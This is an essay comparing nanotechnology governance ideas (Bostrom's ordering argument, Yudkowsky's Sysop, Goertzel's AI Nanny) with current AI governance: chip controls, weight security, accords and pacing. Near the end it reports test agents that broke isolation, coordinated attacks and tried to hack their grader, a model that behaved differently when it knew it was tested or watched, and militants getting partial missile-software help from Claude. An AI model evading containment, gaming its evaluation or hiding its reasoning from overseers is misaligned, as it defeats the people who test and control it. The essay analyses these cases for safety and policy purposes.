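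Bostrom thought coercion could be justified. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built a general-purpose assembler, that designs for dangerous replicators were already on the internet, and that a reliable defence would take much longer to build. He wanted countries to limit the use of assemblers, with thorough monitoring, until the defence was ready. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he thought the others should threaten force and, if necessary, use it. He suggested they might compensate its people afterwards, since many of them would bear little blame for their leaders' decisions. This went much further than anything the Foresight drafters had proposed.

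Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because a ban, like the lock on a house, can be worth having even if it won't stop everyone. Nielsen suggests that public opposition probably stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, even though no law banned them. A technology's commercial potential therefore depends partly on politics.

It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country behind one could strike first with less fear of retaliation. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless people design it very carefully. People still use the idea despite these difficulties. *Preparing for launch*, an essay from the American think tank IFP, argues that the order in which AI capabilities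 arrive may matter as much as which ones arrive, and calls for faster work on defensive technologies.

### The ordering argument

Yudkowsky applied this kind of reasoning to AI and nanotechnology in *Creating Friendly AI*, a year before Bostrom named it. He believed that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but he called this "logically beside the point". He cared instead about how much success with one technology would reduce the danger from the other.

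Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a fuller version. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. With one unstated premise added (the second), his argument runs as follows:

1. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to take that risk at some point.
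2. Somebody will probably build advanced nanotechnology too.
3. A superintelligence with good goals could reduce or eliminate the danger that people will use nanotechnology in war or terrorism.
4. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the danger from superintelligence.

People who built a safe superintelligence before nanotechnology would therefore face mainly one danger, instead of facing both in full, one after the other. Bostrom concluded that the total risk was lowest if they built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

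He had explained the third premise in 2002. A superintelligence could advise governments on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, shortening the time between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. Yudkowsky thought that even AIs of roughly human ability would help, because a Friendly AI employed in nanotechnology would work enthusiastically on immune systems and refuse to work on weapons.

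In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom still preferred to build safe AI first. A blogger's chapter summary, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes his reasons. He expected a superintelligence to make fewer mistakes than people and to be better at recognising when a new technology needed precautions. It could also deal with natural dangers such as asteroids and pandemics.

### A worked example

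Suppose, for illustration, that AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 20 per cent risk. If people build AI first, and a successful AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 30 per cent.

If they build nanotechnology first, they have an 80 per cent chance of surviving it, and then they face the full 30 per cent risk from AI. The total risk is 20% + (0.8 × 30%) = 44 per cent. Building nanotechnology first is better only if it cuts the later AI risk to below 12.5 per cent, because at 12.5 per cent the total risk is 20% + (0.8 × 12.5%) = 30 per cent, the same as building AI first.

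If the AI risk is a and the nanotechnology risk is n, building nanotechnology first is better only if it lowers the AI risk below (a − n)/(1 − n). When nanotechnology is at least as dangerous as AI, this threshold is zero or negative, so building nanotechnology first cannot be better. But if the AI risk is 30 per cent and the nanotechnology risk is 2 per cent, the threshold is about 28.6 per cent, and a small improvement in AI safety would be enough to make nanotechnology first the better choice. The argument for building AI first was therefore most persuasive to people who thought nanotechnology extremely dangerous, as Bostrom did in 2002, when he put its deliberate misuse at the top of his list of sudden disasters.

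The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Total risk, AI first | Total risk, nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AI removes the nanotechnology risk | 30% | 44% |
| Successful AI only halves it, to 10% | 37% | 44% |
| Successful AI has no effect on it | 44% | 44% |
| Successful AI doubles it, to 40%, by speeding up weapons | 58% | 44% |
| Haste raises the AI risk to 50% | 50% | 44% |
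| Computers built with nanotechnology raise the AI risk to 50% | 30% | 60% |

If neither nanotechnology nor AI affects the other, it makes no difference which is built first. Otherwise, the better order depends on how much each would change the danger from the other, and on whether rushing to build AI first would make it more dangerous.

### Would a safe AI remove the danger?

The case for building safe AI first depends on how powerful the AI is. A superintelligence with no rivals could stop anyone from building weapons, but an AI with human-level ability could only refuse to help. Yudkowsky imagined such an AI telling its employer to buy a "tool-level AI" with no conscience, which a weapons laboratory would presumably do.

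He expected a more capable AI to gain power over the physical world quickly. If it could work out how proteins fold, he thought, it could order DNA from one commercial laboratory, have another turn the DNA into proteins, and so obtain nanotechnology almost as fast as the laboratories could work. This now looks too optimistic. By 2022 DeepMind's AlphaFold program had predicted the structures of nearly all known proteins, but no nanofactory followed. This is only a partial test of his idea, because AlphaFold predicts the shapes of existing proteins, while building molecular machines requires designing new ones that work together. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* treats how much sooner AI could bring nanotechnology as a question researchers still need to study.

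If AI did speed up nanotechnology, it might help attackers more than defenders. Bostrom assumed that faster progress would shorten the dangerous period before defences are ready. Nielsen replied that this is "not obvious at all". A defence has to be built, tested and deployed almost everywhere, while a weapon may need to work only once. An AI that made researchers on both sides ten times faster could therefore leave defenders with less time to prepare.

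One safe AI would also not make other AIs safe. Nielsen observes that an AI may respect human values while the AIs its owner's enemies build do not. Forethought's *preparing for the intelligence explosion* likewise rejects the view that people who align AI can simply use it to solve all their other problems. It lists nanotechnology, bioweapons and drone swarms among the dangers that would remain, along with a takeover by whoever controls the superintelligence.

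The third premise therefore requires a safe AI that is powerful enough to overrule everyone else, so the argument for building AI first led to proposals for putting an AI in charge.

### Care against speed

Bostrom's advice to proceed "with great care, as soon as possible" has two aims that can conflict, because rushing can make AI more dangerous. In the example, building AI first remains the better choice unless rushing raises the AI risk above 44 per cent. If successful AI would only halve the nanotechnology risk, that limit falls to about 38 per cent.

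Yudkowsky's own safety measures show the conflict. He proposed a counter for the improvements an AI made to itself. If an AI that normally made about 1,000 improvements a day accumulated 50,000 without a programmer's approval, it would stop trying to improve itself and alert the programmers. At 51,000 it would shut down. The programmers could then update its goals before letting it continue.

But he also wanted any such pause to be short compared with the differences in speed between projects, so that a careless competitor could not overtake a careful team. A team with a year's lead could spend a month checking its AI, but a team with only a week's lead could not, even if it had just found something alarming.

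Yudkowsky thought that skipping safety work would rarely give a project much advantage, because the work would add little to the total effort. He predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend less than a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He based this estimate on his own theory, which nobody had tested on a working system. If Friendliness needed decades of research, a project that skipped it would have an enormous advantage.

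Bostrom became much less keen on developing AI quickly. In his 2014 book, he treated catastrophe as the likely default outcome of building a superintelligence (reviewed in Brundage 2015, *Taking superintelligence seriously*). *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises his view that faster computer hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner and that this was "probably bad".

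Bostrom now distinguished between state risks and step risks. A state risk grows with the time people spend in a dangerous situation, such as a world with nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as building the first superintelligence, and may fall if people prepare for longer. If other disasters carry a 0.1 per cent risk each year, waiting twenty years adds about 2 per cent. The delay is then worthwhile if it cuts a 30 per cent AI risk to below about 28.6 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it has to cut the AI risk to below about 14 per cent. People who expected an early nanotechnology war therefore had more reason than others to build AI quickly.

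This change is consistent with Bostrom's preference for building AI before nanotechnology. If nanotechnology is fifty years away, people can spend forty years on AI and still build it first.

One objection is that Bostrom underestimated the danger of waiting. The reading-group notes include an argument for this by Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, but nobody has seen a civilisation spreading among them. Something apparently prevents this, and it is unlikely to be hostile superintelligence, which would probably spread visibly itself. Other dangers, perhaps ones that strike before AI arrives, may therefore be worse than they seem. This is weak evidence for building AI quickly, because the obstacle may lie in the past; for example, life may almost never begin.

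Some people also wanted superintelligence soon for reasons unrelated to nanotechnology. Almost everyone alive today will die within about a century unless medicine improves dramatically, and a superintelligence might save them. Bostrom distinguished this concern for existing people from an impersonal view that also counts future lives. The impersonal view gives much more weight to safety, because a catastrophe would prevent all later generations from existing.

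### Computers and copied brains

The fourth premise may understate the case for building AI first, because nanotechnology could make AI more dangerous. Bostrom put very powerful computers first on his list of what molecular manufacturing would make possible. Yudkowsky had pointed out that faster computers would make AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly.

*Superintelligence 27* gives similar reasons for concern. With more computing power, developers can rely on brute force and need less understanding of what they are building. Small projects can compete with large ones and may be less careful. An AI may also improve faster than people can respond if abundant hardware is already available. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) similarly wanted researchers to develop AGI and its ethics together "sooner not later", before people who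 cared little about ethics had enough infrastructure to rush ahead.

This part of the argument is sound, but building AI first would not have kept computing power scarce. Conventional chipmakers have since increased it enormously without nanofactories.

In 2002, Bostrom allowed one exception, which was that building nanotechnology first might be better if uploading were a safer route to superintelligence than AI. Uploading means scanning a human brain in detail and running a copy of it on a computer, which nanotechnology would make much easier. Uploads could be safer because they might share human values, and people would already have some idea of how they would behave.

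By 2014 he was less sure about this route. Humans often behave badly, and nobody knows how altering their copied brains would change them. Researchers trying to copy the brain might also learn just enough to build a poorly understood AI modelled on it. Even if uploading succeeded, people would probably still build AI later. In the worked example, if uploading carried a 10 per cent risk of its own, nanotechnology first would be the better choice only if the later AI risk fell below about 3 per cent.

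### Who could choose the order?

Yudkowsky objected that no united "we" existed to carry out Joy's plan, and the same objection applies to the ordering argument. Bostrom wrote that "we" could affect how fast technologies developed and perhaps in what order, but admitted that how much depended on how one defined "we".

Yudkowsky argued for building safe AI first because supporters of a technology can speed it up without anyone else's agreement. But which technology arrives first also depends on how fast everyone else is working. SIAI needed a Friendly AI to arrive before both nanotechnology and a careless AI. Public enthusiasm for AI would help Friendly AI arrive before nanotechnology, but it could also make a careless AI more likely to arrive first, because much of the new money and talent would go to companies that ignored Friendliness.

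Governments can control a technology more easily when it depends on a few suppliers. Nielsen cites ASML, a Dutch company with an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018, the United States pressed for restrictions on ASML's sales to China. Such a policy can change who gets a technology first, but it requires several governments to cooperate, and SIAI had no influence over them.

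AI advanced far ahead of molecular manufacturing, as Yudkowsky wanted, but without the safe AI that was his reason for preferring that order. There is no sign that supporters of the ordering argument caused this. Molecular manufacturing stalled because it was scientifically difficult and attracted little direct funding, while companies invested in AI because it was useful.

He has since reversed his advice on speed. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that a ban on AI development today "would not need to be particularly invasive". Developers of the most advanced systems need huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so governments would know what to look for. Others want a long delay without a permanent ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit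 research foundation, has proposed postponing superintelligence until 2040.

### Yudkowsky's Sysop

CRN wanted human officials to control what nanofactories could build. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had imagined giving a much larger version of this job to an AI. He called the AI the Sysop, short for system operator, the person who runs a computer system.

Yudkowsky began with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises. He doubted that such a world would stay peaceful. Suppose a different AI runs each polis, and new AIs keep appearing. Most may be good, but sooner or later one will be an aggressor, just as anyone who keeps turning over cards will eventually find the ace of spades. If each new AI had a 1 in 52 chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor would reach 50% after about 36 AIs.

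Perfect defences would let a cruel ruler create and torture huge numbers of conscious beings inside a polis that nobody could enter. Yudkowsky therefore thought it likely that a Friendly AI would become a single operating system for the whole solar system. Separate communities like Egan's might still exist on top of it, but he strongly doubted this, because the idea did not seem strange enough to be a real future.

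In his scenario, the AI becomes more intelligent than people and develops nanotechnology by the fastest route. It then offers everyone alive a choice between staying on Earth and becoming software with an equal share of the solar system. People can do what they like with the matter they own, but if someone tries to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the command fails, as an "illegal operation" does on a computer. CRN's nanofactories would have rejected an unsigned pistol design in much the same way.

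Yudkowsky cited *Engines of Creation* for the problem that people who could copy themselves very quickly might leave everyone poor. His solution was to require anyone who created a new person to give that person enough matter and computing power to live on. He did not take the idea of the Sysop from CRN, which did not yet exist.

He also denied that programmers should decide whether to have a Sysop. A Friendly AI would choose a Sysop only if it predicted good results. If no single entity could be trusted with so much power, the AI would prefer many independent civilisations. Yudkowsky did not expect this, because he thought people abuse power as a result of their evolution, which an AI would not share.

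### The singleton and the AI Nanny

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. His 2006 essay "What Is a Singleton?" includes a democratic world government and a dictatorship as well as a dominant machine, so a singleton need not involve AI. The Sysop would be a singleton, and so would a fully effective version of CRN's administration. The term describes how much power the agency has, regardless of whether it uses that power well.

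A singleton might arise without anyone deciding to create one. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the first superintelligence might well have no rivals and be able to defeat any attempt to interfere with its main goal. Whichever programmers finished first would then, in effect, choose a world government when they chose that goal.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested a temporary administrator in "Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?" (2012). His AI Nanny would be only somewhat more intelligent than people. It would control a large force of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. It would work to end disease and scarcity, prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and avoid actions that a strong majority of humanity would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent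 AI. Goertzel presented the Nanny only as an option worth considering.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky also had different purposes for building AI first. Yudkowsky wanted a safe AI that could become a superintelligence as fast as possible, whereas Goertzel wanted the Nanny to delay superintelligence while people learned more about it.

| Administrator | How it enforces its rules | What prevents abuse | Whether people can reverse it |
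|---|---|---|---|
| CRN's human-run body | Approved designs, inspectors and police | Divided powers | Yes, unless those in charge refuse to leave |
| Sysop | Direct control over what matter can do | The AI's own goals | Only if the AI agrees |
| Singleton in general | Varies | Varies | Difficult, because no outside power can force a change |
| AI Nanny | Surveillance and robots | Fixed goals and respect for a strong majority | Planned handover within 200 years |

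A machine would be much better at enforcement than human inspectors. CRN's inspectors could not have searched every basement for a secret nanofactory, and some might have taken bribes. A Sysop would not need to search, because it would control the matter in the basement. That control would also leave people helpless if the Sysop made a mistake.

The builders of an AI administrator might want wealth or status even if the AI did not. Bostrom warned that they could make it serve themselves or whoever paid them. People can watch officials and replace bad ones, but they would have to detect this abuse before switching the AI on. The open, decentralised monitoring that Peterson and colleagues favoured would at least let the public inspect the design beforehand.

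The Sysop's greatest weakness is that it would be hard to reverse. Bostrom argued that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, because an agent that wants one thing has no reason to make itself want something else. But by the same reasoning, an AI with a slightly wrong goal would keep it. His example was an AI that wanted only to make paperclips and resisted every attempt to change that goal. To avoid this, Yudkowsky proposed building an AI that treated its goals as possibly mistaken and welcomed correction. This would work only if the programmers got that feature right, and they might not be able to fix it later.

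The Nanny would have to work for 200 years without a serious fault, so its time limit offers less safety than it seems to. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of failure each year would add up to about 18 per cent over that period. Its instructions might also conflict, because it would have to keep its original goals while listening to people who thought it had misunderstood them. Somebody would have to decide which complaints were valid.

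Writing with Pitt in the same year, Goertzel gave further reasons for doubt. They wrote that probably nobody could guarantee that an advanced AGI would be friendly, and they were deeply sceptical of "self-appointed elite groups" that claimed to know what was best for everyone. Whoever built the Nanny would be hard to distinguish from such a group.

A human-run administration could at least have started work before the dangerous technology arrived. A Sysop or a Nanny could not protect people from careless AI projects until somebody had built it safely. In 2001, Yudkowsky relied on persuasion to restrain those projects.

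## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

Training an advanced AI model is very expensive and takes scarce equipment that few organisations own, so controlling training resembles controlling nuclear weapons. The finished model is a file that can be copied very cheaply, so controlling it is more like controlling a nanofactory.

### Training a model and running a copy

Companies train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Anyone who has the weights can then run a copy on far fewer chips.

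By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, while generating text takes about two per token. Training on, say, 20 trillion tokens therefore takes as much arithmetic as generating 60 trillion. Someone generating a million tokens a day with the model would need more than 160,000 years to reach that total.

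If training the model took three months, the same chips could then run about 670,000 copies of it, each writing a million tokens a day. The real number would be lower, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. A single nanofactory would need more than 19 doublings to produce 670,000 machines. But nanofactories could keep doubling, whereas the AI company would have to buy more chips to run more copies.

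| Property | Nanofactory, as its planners imagined it | Training a frontier model | Running a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | None once it works | Advanced chips and a great deal of electricity | A much smaller number of chips |
| Cost | High for the first, low for the rest | High for each new generation | Low |
| Copying | Makes the hardware as well as the design | Produces the file that people can copy | Instant, but each running copy needs chips |
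| Visibility | Fits on a kitchen counter | Large buildings, with hidden activity inside | Hard to find on a small scale |
| Speed | Minutes to days per generation | Months per generation | Immediate |
| Civilian and military use | The same machine | The same model | The same copy |

### Chips instead of carbon

Governments could not have rationed carbon, but they can restrict advanced chips, which only a few companies know how to make. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, backs limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

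Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, doubt that such limits will achieve much. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they argue that export controls have not prevented a drift towards rough parity, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek. Amodei still sees a gap, but writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Chip controls may therefore give a lead of some months, though not a monopoly. Export controls could not have given even that lead over a country that already had one unrestricted nanofactory.

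The cost of training also keeps most people out. Hibbard was right that wealthy organisations would own the leading systems. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion, the most in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Ten researchers working in secret could not match such a company. The Foresight drafters' argument about the 0.01 per cent who would ignore a ban is therefore much weaker against a limit on frontier training than against a ban on assemblers.

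The first nanofactory would probably have been expensive too, but it could have made the next one for little more than the price of materials and power. AI companies have to pay again for each generation of models. That expense may not protect governments for long, because better methods and cheaper chips keep reducing the cost of reaching a given level of ability. A limit that affects a handful of companies today might have to cover hundreds in a few years, as Gubrud expected with assemblers.

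### One stolen file

CRN feared that a single leaked design would defeat its controls, and AI companies now have much the same fear about model weights. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). UA.News reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

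In 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked onto a public forum about a week after the company began sharing them with researchers. Other companies, including DeepSeek, publish weights deliberately. If Chinese developers stay 6 to 12 months behind the leading American companies and continue to publish, then within about a year anyone will be able to download models close to the ones those companies sell now. This is a rough estimate, since the gap varies from task to task and developers could stop publishing.

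An AI model that customers use over the internet resembles the nanofactory CRN preferred, which would have had a permanent link to a central controller. The company running the model sees every request and can refuse it or close the account. A downloaded model is more like the unrestricted nanofactory CRN feared, which nobody could have switched off from outside. But the owner of a downloaded model can run only as many copies as their chips allow, while the owner of an unrestricted nanofactory could have used it to make working nanofactories for all their friends.

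### What could an inspector see?

The buildings and power lines that frontier training needs are hard to hide. But *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The column compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. By the same reasoning, governments could more easily agree on how many chips a data centre may hold than on what those chips may do.

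Amodei takes SALT, the Cold War negotiations that capped missile numbers, as his model for a "speed limit" on AI that improves its successors. The columnist replies that nothing can measure a rate of self-improvement the way satellites can count missiles. OpenAI has proposed setting thresholds for progress using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Altmann's inspectors would not have had this problem, because they would have measured in centimetres.

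Outsiders cannot confirm a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody will see the training begin. The best outside evidence is the company's share prospectus, which mentioned a delay. The blogger still believes that the company delayed something, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk.

### Months instead of minutes

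In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is much faster than most legislatures work, but far slower than Gubrud's fifteen-minute assemblers. A government that discovered a forbidden training run would probably have weeks to respond.

The leading American developers, however, are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial." It would use up half of a three-month lead. Yudkowsky described this conflict between care and speed in 2001, but developers now also have products and shareholders to consider.

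AI could also shorten the time between generations by doing more of the research itself. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait about 60 to 90 days. Suppose each generation takes four months and helps to build the next. Two years would then allow six generations, or about four with a full 60-day wait each time. The effect would be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Still, the rule would lengthen each generation, and the length of a generation mattered most in Gubrud's arithmetic.

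AI lacks the physical output that made Gubrud's nanotechnology arms race so alarming. Gubrud expected mass-produced shelters and interceptors to weaken nuclear deterrence, but software cannot build these by itself. Factories run by AI could eventually do so, but they would multiply much more slowly than nanofactories. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep vital systems off networks.

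### One model for civilians and soldiers

The two technologies are most alike in having both civilian and military uses. To switch from one to the other, a nanofactory's owner would only have had to load another file, just as an AI model's user only has to type a different request. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* cites a Washington Post report that militants in northern Yemen used Anthropic's model, Claude, while writing guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude blocked many but not all of their requests. After a test failed, they returned for help finding the fault. They did not succeed in developing the weapons.

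Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military versions look almost identical, and both are so deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces that inspections would expose unrelated secrets. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but AI inspectors might have to examine a model's algorithms, training data and uses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider it a fundamental mistake to model an AI agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

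A mature nanofactory would have belonged in the same dead zone. But their objection seems too strong when applied to a limit on the size of training runs, because inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without reading any code. They would still learn how much computing power a country had, which its government might prefer to hide, but this would reveal far less than access to the model itself.

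Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies, rather than a universal treaty, to make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies might join to keep access to profitable markets. Altmann's size limits for small robots were also meant to make military technology recognisable. An army cannot easily disguise a robot's length, but it could run an unmarked copy of a civilian model on ordinary chips and deny it.

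### A nanofactory has no aims

A nanofactory would build what its file specified and then stop, so if something went wrong, the cause would be a person or a fault. AI agents, models that act on computers with little supervision, can also do things nobody told them to do.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The New Indian Express reports that, without being asked, the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group succeed, and tried to break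 into the program grading them. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, rather than steal the answers.

The agents did this by persistently pursuing a goal and treating the barriers around them as obstacles, which did not require them to be conscious or hostile. The test was about hacking, so it was unsurprising that they broke into computers, and people had built the enclosure that failed. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* leaves open whether such incidents show an uncontrollable technology or just negligence throughout the industry. Either explanation weakens the comparison with nanotechnology, because even a negligently built nanofactory would not have organised 700 others.

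The Foresight design rules relied on machines not looking for a way round them. A constructor in the broadcast architecture would stop once it lost its signal, but OpenAI's agents got past their isolation and kept working. Jacobstein's argument for many layers of safeguards has the same problem. Suppose an attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. One accidental test will probably do no harm, but if 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 per cent. That chance could be higher if the agents share what they learn.

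AI is harder to inspect for the same reason. A nanofactory's blueprint would pass or fail a checksum regardless of who was watching. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra correctly identified that it was being tested around half the time. When the testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers said they could not determine whether the model was safe. A model that behaves well under these conditions may be safe, or it may have learned how to behave during tests.

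Human attackers were the hardest problem for nanotechnology's planners, and AI developers have to worry about them too. But AI developers also need safeguards that work when the system itself is searching for weaknesses. Yudkowsky's 2001 guidelines came closer to addressing this problem than the Foresight Guidelines did, since he expected any safeguard that relied on an AI's ignorance to fail.

### Restricted access

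Some of the nanotechnology proposals now have working counterparts. OpenAI's policy on Astra resembles the Foresight rule that reserved dangerous capabilities for responsible developers. The company sells the public a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking capabilities. A company can do this without a treaty or a world administration because customers use the model on computers that the company controls.

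The resemblance ends with how each technology would block misuse. CRN's nanofactory would have rejected every design without a valid signature, but an AI company has to judge requests in ordinary language, and a patient user can divide a forbidden project into requests that look harmless. The militants in Yemen got some help even though Claude blocked many of their requests. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing.

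The developers decide who counts as responsible, and Jacobstein expected countries to disagree about that. A company can decide quickly, but it also has a commercial interest in the decision.

### Voluntary promises

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the closest counterpart to the Foresight Guidelines. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The signatories include developers of the most powerful models and the main supplier of their chips. One small company supported the Foresight Guidelines, and nobody yet had a dangerous machine to apply them to.

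The accord is as voluntary as the Guidelines were, but it faces much more competitive pressure. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company complained of making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. AI companies do sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily, but this puts them at a disadvantage, and each can reasonably doubt that the others will join in.

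Outside inspectors might reduce that doubt. Version 4 of the Foresight Guidelines proposed third-party inspectors who would protect trade secrets. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but protecting trade secrets has proved a serious difficulty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect intellectual property.

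On 9 November 2026, the French president Emmanuel Macron announced the Paris Call, which asks developers to provide ways of shutting down their models. These shutdown mechanisms resemble the off switch in a broadcast architecture, but they can work only on copies that the developer still controls. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among seven companies that took part. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power.

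### Calls to slow down together

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, proposed that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and then that an agreement be sought with China. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a complete pause. The ban resembles Altmann's limits on particular weapons, and the complete pause resembles relinquishment.

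Amodei does not recommend the highest level now. In the second part of the essay, published on 30 November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might get powerful AI first. The Foresight Guidelines gave much the same reason for opposing a ban in 2000. Mowshowitz points out that this objection is to an American pause that China does not join, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everybody.

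On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safety methods improve. Its statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, presents these limits as a way to preserve human control. According to NDTV Profit, the reason is that even an AI that behaved exactly as intended might end up beyond human control. Nanofactories needed no such limit because they would not have been more intelligent than their owners. People worried instead about how many there would be and who would own them.

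International pacing is still mostly a proposal. President Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei gave the newspaper grounds for suspicion, since he wants the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China. A new public campaign, Team Human, is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, but CRN's call for a world administration also had public supporters, and no government backed it.

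AI does give rivals one reason to cooperate that was weaker in Gubrud's arms race. The winner of a race to build nanoweapons would probably have controlled them, but the winner of a race to AGI might lose control of it, in which case both countries would suffer. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes this danger. In the model, two countries choose whether to race or pause based on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists.

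The model has four outcomes: both countries pause willingly, both race, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. According to the columnist, the model shows that the sprint ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and that cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. If so, sharing evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack could do more for an agreement than export controls. However, the model is a simplified game, and the result depends on governments believing the evidence.

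### What do scholars compare AI with?

Most scholars who look for a precedent choose nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts that the technologies differ greatly but thinks the analogy can still supply concepts, warn against failed methods and make radical proposals seem more legitimate. Nanotechnology could be useful in the same ways, especially as a source of failed methods, although its proposals failed without being tried.

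*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons on three grounds: the danger is similar in scale, rival superpowers have a long record of verified agreements, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas. Familiarity makes the analogy easier to explain but not more accurate. The strongest reason is the record of agreements, which nanotechnology lacks.

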